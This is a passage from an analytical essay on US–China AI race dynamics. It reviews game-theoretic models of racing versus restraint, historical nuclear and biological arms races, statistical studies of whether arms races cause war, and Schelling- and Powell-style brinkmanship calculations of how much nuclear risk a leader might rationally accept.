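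Restraint looks more promising in a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests, assuming that a superintelligence built by a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and one built by a pausing state has none. What matters most is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little technological uncertainty, their equations give these results:

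- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If one state is well ahead, it can also, under some conditions, pause while the state behind races. The leading state expects to win anyway, and cutting corners is the other's best chance of catching up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly reports that falling behind led human players to choose unsafe development. The players weren't government leaders, but the result is a reason to worry about whichever government thinks it is losing.

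Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive in this model. Roussel and colleagues interpret the uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their equations, greater uncertainty reduces how much racing improves a state's chance of winning, which is much the same effect as in the RAND model.

The word "moratorium" is a little misleading here, because when both states pause in the model, they still race, only more carefully, and one of them still wins superintelligence. The contest is still winner-takes-all, so the loser gets nothing, which is what makes leaders afraid to hold back.

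Roussel and colleagues think leaders are coming to see a catastrophe as worse than they once thought. They cite opinion polls, international summits, warnings from researchers and Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and researchers and the public may be much more worried than the people who would decide whether to race.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, models sabotage between China and the United States. In the simplest version, the two countries would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the outcome worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse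 or AI that doesn't share its makers' aims.

Repeated play can sustain restraint in the other RAND model, where countries earn ordinary returns from AI in each round until AGI arrives and ends the game. But restraint has to earn a country sufficiently more in each round than racing alone would, and the amount needed rises with the chance that AGI arrives in that round. In the earlier example, where accelerating alone is worth 2.4, and with *c* set at 1, restraint has to earn about 0.16 more per round if that chance is 10 per cent and 1.4 more if it is 50 per cent.

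Restraint would be harder to maintain if leaders thought AGI was close, and harder still if faster development also made more money in the meantime, since a country would then need some way to detect and punish cheating. Punishment may be impossible if the cheat has already won. Jervis thinks states that are content with the existing order come into conflict less often than they might because they usually deal with one another in a series of small transactions, where one betrayal does little harm. A race for a decisive strategic advantage would be a single enormous transaction, so one betrayal could decide the outcome.

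Two models seem to give opposite results on secrecy. In *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. But in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The teams in the first model have no agreement to keep, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners, whereas leaders trying to keep an agreement need to know whether the other side is cheating. A leader might therefore want inspectors who can confirm that a rival has slowed down, without wanting to know exactly how far behind the rival is.

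### What the models leave out

All of this assumes that both sides would gain from restraint, which Sarah Kreps disputes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. The 1983 article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. Enforcement is especially hard if an agreement would let one side grow strong enough to break it, which is a commitment problem.

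Companies are the most obvious omission for the United States. In the RAND model, governments set the pace and companies follow. But American companies race for their own reasons and may have less to lose than their country. Suppose a company had the payoffs in the worked example but would lose only 2 from a catastrophe, rather than 10, because it can't lose more than it is worth. With a 15 per cent risk, racing alone would be worth 3.7 to it and racing against another racer 0.7. The company would then be in a prisoner's dilemma even though the two governments were in a stag hunt.

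A president who trusted Xi completely would still have to restrain the AI companies. Having more companies may not help, because *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts effort towards speed.

Domestic politics can also change what a leader wants. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election every four years may make choices that don't serve the country's long-term interests. A political reward for racing worth slightly more than 0.5 would turn the stag hunt in the table back into a prisoner's dilemma. That reward could come from voters who want to beat China or from industries that profit from the race. But voters might also reward restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should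 develop superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which did the polling, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

Leaders may also disagree about the danger, and so about which game they are in. Most of these models give both sides the same estimate of the risk, but suppose one leader puts it at 15 per cent and the other at 5 per cent, whether one side races or both. The sceptical leader thinks racing alone is worth 3.5 and will race whatever the other does. If the worried leader knows this, he will race too, unless he thinks a second racer would add enough to the danger. So one leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction could start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid.

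Misreading a rival's motives can also lead a leader to race. Jervis describes leaders who know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume that everyone else knows it too. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. American officials would repeat his mistake if they took China's spending on chips as proof of aggressive aims.

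The opposite mistake, overestimating a rival's interest in mutual restraint, can be worse. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances they could satisfy, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. If a leader today holds back because he thinks he is in a stag hunt, but his rival wants dominance for its own sake, he will end up with the outcome he most feared, in which only his rival races.

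## What did leaders do in earlier arms races?

Leaders in the nuclear age mostly raced when they thought a rival's head start would be disastrous, and held back when they thought they could tolerate a rival who cheated. They often misjudged the rival, and they didn't always change course when they learned the truth.

### Racing against rivals who weren't racing

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear of Germany. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and the refugee physicist Leo Szilárd thought Hitler might get a bomb before anyone else. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and in its peak year it cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

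In June 1942, Germany's leaders decided against a similar effort to build an atomic bomb. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and they needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. Their leading nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, also couldn't guarantee that fission wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

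In November 1944 Allied investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project, which had begun as a race against Germany, carried on. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, left because he thought its purpose had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September that they might use the bomb on Japan.

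*Are you really in a race?* concludes that the Manhattan Project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade. That is a harsh verdict on the 1941 decision, because US leaders could not have known then that Germany would later drop out. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser suggests a fairer test, which is whether arming was a state's best way to protect itself in its situation. Roosevelt could pass that test even if he was wrong about whether Hitler would build a bomb. Continuing after 1944 is harder to defend as a race, since Germany had dropped out.

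The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In November the Gaither Report, written by outside experts for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, didn't join its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect the money.

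Eisenhower had photographs from spy planes and doubted the most alarming estimates. He sped up some missile programmes but resisted much of the spending that the Gaither panel wanted. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, which he won.

In 1961, by Ellsberg's account, American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had four ICBMs. The United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but had chosen not to build many of the early ones. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders began their own build-up a few years later, and the American one may have helped to prompt it.

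Correcting the mistake could also cause trouble. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that the Americans knew they were ahead. Khrushchev had already announced the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded, although *Are you really in a race?* treats that test as a response to the speech. More plausibly, Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation and trusted Kennedy less afterwards.

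### Racing against Stalin

In June 1946 Truman's representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, so each government was asking the other to rely on a promise that might be broken.

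*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them try to explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tensions, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

Both governments gave the other grounds for suspicion. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies were stealing American designs. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the talks were going on. American officials also overestimated how long their monopoly would last. One estimate gave the Soviets a decade, but they tested a bomb in August 1949. (A few Americans had wanted to attack before that could happen.)

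The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led to an argument over whether the United States should build the hydrogen bomb. That October, the scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Most of them thought the United States should never build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too. They thought the Americans could probably detect a violation from outside the country responsible, and that if the Soviets built one anyway, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

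Truman wasn't persuaded by the arguments against building the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 he met three senior advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build it, and concluded that he had no choice. He was right that they could, as Soviet physicists were already working on designs and tested one in August 1953, nine months after the first full American test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

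But Truman's question left out whether the United States could safely let the Soviets go first. His scientific advisers believed it could, though nobody knows whether they were right. At the time, the Americans didn't have a working design for a hydrogen bomb, and they only found one in 1951.

### Germ weapons

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle and largely unnecessary for a nuclear power. Cheap biological weapons would mostly help countries that couldn't afford nuclear ones. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspection system.

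Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat, and at least partly for that reason they secretly carried out the largest biological weapons programme in history, as *Are you really in a race?* recounts. The Americans did not cheat, and they didn't grasp the scale of the Soviet programme until a scientist defected in 1989. Fear may not have been the Soviets' only motive, since being the only country with a weapon can also be an advantage.

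Nixon had stopped but had no good way to prove it. A closed laboratory looks much the same whether the work has ended or moved somewhere else. A government that halted a dangerous AI project would have the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, because it could have copied the software to another data centre.

### Tests, missile defences and Reykjavik

In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. Eisenhower faced public alarm about fallout, and thought the United States had a lead in warhead design that a halt would help preserve. Khrushchev had just finished a series of tests. Neither trusted the other, and talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspections because seismologists could easily mistake a small underground test for an earthquake.

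The Soviets kept to the moratorium for almost three years. In September 1961 they resumed testing with a large series that they had clearly been preparing during the talks. The Americans resumed two weeks later. In 1963 the three governments agreed to ban every kind of test except underground ones, which they couldn't reliably detect from abroad.

In 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each country could defend two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces the treaty directly to mutual assured destruction, in which each side could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. A country with missile defences might be tempted to strike first, and the other side could usually overwhelm those defences by building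 more missiles, which cost less. Both leaders therefore had reason to keep the treaty even without goodwill.

Each side could also check the other's compliance from space. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. But the race continued despite mutual vulnerability, as both sides went on adding warheads to their offensive missiles.

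In Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because of Reagan's plan for a space-based missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan saw the shield as insurance against cheating and offered to share it. Gorbachev doubted that any president would share it, and feared it could protect the United States from retaliation after a first strike. He insisted on confining the work to laboratories for ten years.

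The shield never worked as Reagan had hoped, so the two men gave up the deal over a capability that didn't exist. But early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped making missile cuts in Europe depend on American concessions over the shield. He still had no proof that it would fail, but he had come to think that the Soviet Union could cope if it worked. That December he and Reagan agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles and allow inspectors on each other's territory.

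### China's small arsenal

China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it kept a few hundred warheads at most, while the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands. Mao Zedong, and later Deng Xiaoping, regarded both superpowers as dangerous but thought a small force that could survive an attack would deter them. China was also poor, and its early missiles were slow to prepare for launch, so it probably showed some of this restraint because it lacked the money and technology to do more.

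China is no longer limiting itself to a small nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and it expects over 1,000 by 2030. Chinese leaders may think they need more missiles to be sure that some get through, because the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and has since improved its missile defences and precision weapons. Xi may also want more freedom to act over Taiwan, or a larger force to match China's wealth. It is hard to tell from outside which of these explanations is right, and all of them may be.

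### Why some leaders held back

How useful leaders thought a weapon was explains much of whether they raced to build it or held back. Nixon gave up germ weapons, which he thought had little value, and the ABM Treaty restricted defences that seemed likely to fail. But leaders can disagree with each other, and with their advisers, about how useful a weapon is. Soviet leaders paid for a vast programme to make germ weapons, and Truman built the hydrogen bomb even though his scientific advisers saw no military need for it.

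Verification helped more to sustain agreements than to start them. The 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty limited things each side could observe, while the biological weapons ban had no way to check compliance and the Soviets broke it on a huge scale. Nixon in 1969 and Mao in the 1960s didn't need verification, because neither man's restraint depended on what his rival did.

Cost mattered most to countries that had little to spare, such as Germany in 1942 and China after 1964, while the United States could afford missiles it didn't need. Decisions also depended on who the leader was. Eisenhower and Kennedy responded differently to fear of the same missile gap, and Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted the inspections that Gorbachev agreed to.

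Most of the leaders who showed restraint had a fallback if the rival cheated. Nixon had nuclear weapons, and Mao thought a few surviving missiles would be enough. This fits Jervis's argument about when a state can safely wait. A leader who expected AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have no such fallback.

These ten cases are famous, so they don't show how often leaders race or how often they misjudge their rivals. *Are you really in a race?* picks its main examples because the rival wasn't racing in them. American leaders have also underestimated rivals, as they did with the first Soviet atomic bomb and the Soviet germ weapons.

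### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have compared disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that didn't. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers and found that an arms race had preceded almost all of those that became wars. Wallace measured a race by estimating how fast each side's military spending was growing before the dispute and multiplying the two rates.

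Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, criticised both Wallace's index and his choice of cases. Because the index multiplies the two sides' growth rates, it can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. Growth of 30 per cent on one side and 3 per cent on the other gives 90, while 9 per cent on both sides gives only 81. Wallace had also split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries, which supplied most of his wars. When Diehl tried to repeat the study with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, the difference Wallace had found shrank so much that it could easily have been due to chance.

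Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation each time, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table gives one of her results, which uses Diehl's measure of an arms race.

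| Study | Disputes between major powers | Became war after an arms race | Became war without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's figures, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if it followed an arms race. But almost three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race didn't become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

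All three studies start with disputes, so they leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races among "strategic rivals" between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. The racing rivals had more disputes and more wars, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arms races deterred them. In newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, 20 of the 95 that followed a mutual build-up became wars (21 per cent), compared with 180 of the other 2,229 (8 per cent).

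It is much harder to show that the arms race caused the war. Countries arm against enemies, and enemies are more likely to fight anyway. Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the mathematical study of arms races, included this hostility in his equations. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, the first country's arms change at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

*k* is how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, *a* is how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is its grievance, which makes it arm even if the rival has no weapons. If the rival behaves the same way and *a* is greater than *k*, both countries' arms levels settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*). Doubling the grievance doubles the arms on both sides, and might also make war more likely for reasons unrelated to the arms.

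Grievances alone could produce numbers much like the real ones. In a hypothetical set of 800 disputes, 200 are between bitter enemies and 600 are between milder rivals. Whether or not there is an arms race, 30 per cent of the bitter disputes and 5 per cent of the mild ones become wars. If an arms race comes before 120 of the bitter disputes but only 60 of the mild ones, 39 of the 180 disputes with an arms race become wars (22 per cent), compared with 51 of the 620 without one (8 per cent), even though arms races have no effect on war in this example.

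Gibler and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation to war, and still found that arms races were associated with both. That makes pure coincidence less likely, but a statistical model can only adjust for hostility that researchers have measured. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for better theory and tests that could tell a direct link from an indirect or spurious one. *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, a historical essay from History News Network, argues that political conflicts drive both the arms races and the wars. Hitler planned wars of expansion before Britain and France began to rearm in response, so their rearmament can hardly explain his aims.

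*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) is more reassuring. It used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found no short-run rise in conflict when military spending went up. A 12 per cent increase in spending was associated with a 2 per cent lower chance of conflict ten years later. That is a relative change, so the average chance across countries and years, 26 per cent, would fall to about 25.5 per cent.

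Most of those conflicts were civil wars, which are weak evidence about great powers. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, they found no significant effect on direct conflict between the two. They found a decline only when they included indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, and that analysis covered just 61 conflicts. One country's higher spending also isn't the same as an arms race between two. The results are a reason to doubt that military build-ups generally cause wars, but some arms races could still be dangerous.

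*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) reports that arms races are most likely to begin in rivalries over territory and early in a new leader's tenure, when rivals are less sure what to expect. The United States and China are at odds over Taiwan, and Trump's successor will take office in January 2029. But most of the evidence on arms races concerns conventional weapons, and Sample's later work suggests that nuclear weapons may reduce any danger arms races create.

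### How far this carries over to AI

Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon. Nixon could give up germ weapons without harming American hospitals or factories. A leader who gave up AI would lose much more, so restraint is more plausible if it covers only a dangerous part of the technology, such as attempts to build superintelligence. Governments would have to agree on where that part begins, which is harder than counting missile interceptors.

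The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and the germ weapons programme, so it could end either by stopping the money. It couldn't halt private companies' work on superintelligence that way. But companies advertise their products and compete for the same researchers, so a government may find a whole national effort harder to hide than it was in 1942. Ord, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, expects key ideas to leak even from an AI project with security as tight as at Los Alamos. Leaks would make a long monopoly less likely, but they would also keep rivals close behind.

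Statistical studies of arms races apply to AI less well than the case studies do, because researchers mostly measured military spending, and nobody knows how much AI spending to count as military. Huntington (1987), in an essay first published in 1958, asked when arms races lead to war and when they take its place. He thought races in numbers of weapons were more dangerous than races in technology, partly because a major invention lets the side that is behind start again almost level. AI is mainly a race in technology, but this reason for optimism would not apply if AI that speeds up AI research widened a lead instead of closing it, as it could.

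The hydrogen bomb looks like the closest precedent if leaders believe that superintelligence is possible and that its first owner would dominate everyone else. Germ weapons would be a better comparison if leaders came to think that its owner couldn't control it. Nixon's advisers thought a nuclear power could do without germ weapons, and a president might likewise decide that ordinary AI was enough.

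## How much nuclear risk is it rational to accept?

How much risk is rational depends mostly on how bad a leader thinks conceding would be. In an ordinary dispute, even a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war can be too much. But a leader who thinks conceding would be half as bad as a nuclear war could rationally accept a risk of 20 per cent or more. "Rational" here means only that the leader chooses the option with the best expected result by his own beliefs and values, which may be mistaken or selfish.

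### The threat that leaves something to chance

When two countries both have a second-strike capability, a leader who threatens to launch unless his rival gives way would get his own country destroyed by carrying out the threat, so the rival has little reason to believe him. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) asks why the two arsenals don't cancel each other out, since each side can do the other more harm in a war than any dispute is worth.

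The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader can't believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but he can believably do something that might lead to one. Schelling (1980) gives the example of two people in a boat. If one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so hard that it might tip over by accident, the other may well start rowing.

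Brinkmanship means putting pressure on a rival by raising the risk of a nuclear war that neither side wants. In a crisis, a state could do this by sending an armoured column to Berlin after the Soviets had closed the road, or by putting its nuclear forces on alert. Such moves make a false alarm or a misunderstood order more likely to start a war, and the rival can reduce the danger by giving way. Schelling pictures the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, where nobody can be sure how likely he is to slip.

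The danger behind a threat has to be real. Schelling points out that a leader can't just announce that he was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. He has to do something that makes everyone less confident of keeping control. But if he has misjudged his rival, threatening possible war is safer than threatening certain war. If he threatens a 5 per cent chance of war and the rival goes ahead anyway, he still has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding war.

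Schelling also distinguishes deterring a rival from compelling one. A leader who wants to deter can wait for the rival to move. To compel a rival to stop something already under way, a leader often has to start the punishment and continue it until the rival complies, so the risk accumulates. A risk of 1 per cent a week reaches about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. Getting a rival to shut down an AI project would mean compelling him, so it would be harder than deterring him from starting one.

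### Working out the threshold

Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who had feared the missile gap, analysed threats from the victim's side in a 1959 lecture series. In one of his examples, a woman passed a New York bank teller a note saying that she would throw acid in his face unless he gave her money. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, puts illustrative numbers on this choice. Suppose the teller loses 20 if he pays, nothing if he resists and she is bluffing, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. He should pay if he thinks the chance that she will throw it is above 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

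The same reasoning gives a leader's resolve, the greatest risk of war he will run rather than concede. Let winning be worth 1, conceding *c* and nuclear war −*D*. Suppose the rival will yield unless war comes first. If the risk of war is *r*, the leader should stand firm when

$$(1-r)-rD>c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad r<\frac{1-c}{1+D}$$

Powell derives the same threshold in different notation. If *D* = 99, war is 100 points worse than winning. In an ordinary dispute, where the side that concedes loses only the prize (*c* = 0), the threshold is 1 per cent. If conceding would be about half as bad as war (*c* = −49), the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

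These figures assume that the rival will yield, but he might not. Suppose he yields only with probability *p*, and otherwise the leader ends up either at war or conceding after all. Standing firm is then worth a total risk of war of up to

$$r<\frac{p(1-c)}{D+c}$$

If *p* is 0.2 and conceding is half as bad as war, the threshold falls from 50 to 20 per cent. At that threshold, the leader has a 20 per cent chance of ending up 50 points better off than if he had conceded at once, and the same chance of ending up 50 points worse off.

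| What the leader thinks conceding would mean | *c* | Highest acceptable risk if the rival yields unless war comes | Highest acceptable risk if the rival yields with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing an ordinary dispute | 0 | 1% | 0.2% |
| A one-in-ten chance of something as bad as nuclear war | −9.9 | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| Something about half as bad as nuclear war | −49 | 50% | 20% |
| Something about four-fifths as bad as nuclear war | −79 | 80% | 80% |

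In the last row, the leader would commit himself to certain war if the rival refused, even though he expects a refusal four times out of five. He would still prefer to back down once the rival had refused, so he would need a way to bind himself. Only a leader who thought conceding was at least as bad as war could believably threaten to start one deliberately.

In these figures, the threshold depends mostly on how bad a leader believes losing would be. Doubling the value of winning an ordinary dispute raises it only from 1 to about 2 per cent, but believing that conceding carries a one-in-ten chance of something as bad as nuclear war raises it to almost 11 per cent. An adviser who convinced a president that a rival's superintelligence was that dangerous would therefore give him a reason to run about eleven times the risk. Persuading him that the United States could catch up later would give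 him a reason to accept less risk.

Treating nuclear war as worse doesn't much reduce the risk it is rational to accept if losing is treated as proportionally worse too. With *D* at 999 and conceding still half as bad (*c* = −499), the first threshold is still 50 per cent. A leader therefore has to judge how bad losing an AI race would be compared with nuclear war. One who expects permanent subjugation might see them as almost equally bad. But most of his citizens would be alive after he conceded, and his country might still have its nuclear deterrent. His comparison may also be wrong if he counts his own loss of power in *c*, or leaves deaths in other countries out of *D*.

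Conceding or waiting can carry a nuclear risk too, if the rival might strike first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, uses "critical risk" for how likely an enemy attack would have to be before striking first looked as good as waiting:

$$q^*=\frac{\text{value of peace}-\text{value of striking first}}{\text{value of peace}-\text{value of being struck first}}$$

Suppose a leader values peace at 0 and being struck first at −100. If striking first is worth −90 because many of the enemy's missiles would survive, he should wait unless he is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If a first strike would destroy most of them and is worth −20, he should strike if the chance of an attack is more than 20 per cent, and an ambiguous radar warning might persuade him. Ellsberg therefore worried about plans to put vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles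 would make an American first strike more effective but would not survive a Soviet one, so both governments would have more reason to strike first.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

Powell argues that there would be no crises if both sides knew whose resolve was greater. The less resolute leader would know he would eventually back down, so he would do it at the start and avoid the danger. Crises happen because each leader thinks he may be the more resolute one.

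Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are risks of war. The leader willing to go further wins, but both run the risk until one quits, so each has a reason to stop well short of his resolve, the greatest risk he would accept. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. Pushing further would make the rival somewhat more likely to yield, but the extra chance of winning wouldn't be worth the extra chance of war.

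The 1.5 per cent depends on numbers Powell chose for illustration, but the gap matters for the AI argument. A leader who says he would risk a 10 per cent chance of war to stop a rival's superintelligence might in practice give up much earlier. (He might also have overstated his resolve, since a reputation for toughness makes rivals more likely to back down.)

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) finds that the more resolute state may lose, and that clearing up misperceptions can make a crisis less stable. In the 2003 model, the danger is greatest when it is unclear which state is more resolute. If a leader learns that an opponent he took for weak is about as determined as he is, his beliefs become more accurate but he is less sure who will back down. Trump and Xi have said little about what they think losing an AI race would cost, so each would have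 to guess how far the other would go.

Leaders also choose how much military force to use, and more force can bring more risk. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds this trade-off to the analysis of brinkmanship and finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article in *International Organization*, applies similar reasoning to peacetime and concludes that the risk of accidental nuclear escalation can either raise or lower the amount a state must spend on conventional forces to deter an attack.

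### Do more nuclear weapons help a leader win?

A country with more nuclear weapons than its rival might suffer less in a nuclear war, perhaps because it could destroy some of the rival's missiles first. Its *D* would then be smaller, so its leader could rationally run more risk. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) builds a theory of nuclear superiority on the logic of brinkmanship. Kroenig's later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, tests the idea on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in high-stakes crises and finds that the state with the larger arsenal was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

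In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 demands that states backed with threats of military force between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons are a poor way to seize territory, and that using them to punish someone would badly hurt the interests of the state that did so, though they may still be good for deterrence.

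Both findings could be true, because the two datasets cover different cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, over demands of every kind. Kroenig compares nuclear states with one another when the stakes are high. Nuclear weapons might not make a demand over fishing rights any more likely to succeed, but still matter in a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis.

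Kroenig's finding looks fragile, however. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a reanalysis of his 2013 study, found that the link between superiority and success didn't hold under reasonable changes to the coding of the crises or to the statistical model. With only 52 pairings, reclassifying a few outcomes can change the result. The pairings also aren't fully independent, since one crisis can supply several of them.

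Other critics doubt that leaders think as his theory requires. A review of his book from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the American National Defense University, asks whether any political stake would be worth 50 million casualties but not 70 million. That is a good question if war is certain, but brinkmanship involves only a chance of war. If superiority cuts casualties from 70 million to 50 million, and *D* falls in proportion from 99 to about 71, the threshold in an ordinary dispute rises from 1 to 1.4 per cent. Superiority could therefore matter in theory, but a modest change in how bad a leader thinks losing would be has a much larger effect.

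H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international history and security, summarises two further objections from Charles Glaser. He argues that even the smaller arsenal could make the stronger country's society collapse, which would cancel any advantage in numbers. He also argues that leaders in many crises between nuclear powers never considered using nuclear weapons, so the size of their arsenals can't have decided how those crises ended.

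Sechser and Fuhrmann's result also has weaknesses. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, on their later book, Dan Reiter notes that the record contains only 19 overt nuclear threats. Most demands by nuclear states don't rely on their nuclear weapons. The book also acknowledges that nuclear threats seemed to influence events in two important cases.

Success rates can also mislead. Suppose, following an example on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are identical, but the strong states gain three times as much. Nuclear states might similarly be using their advantage to demand more.

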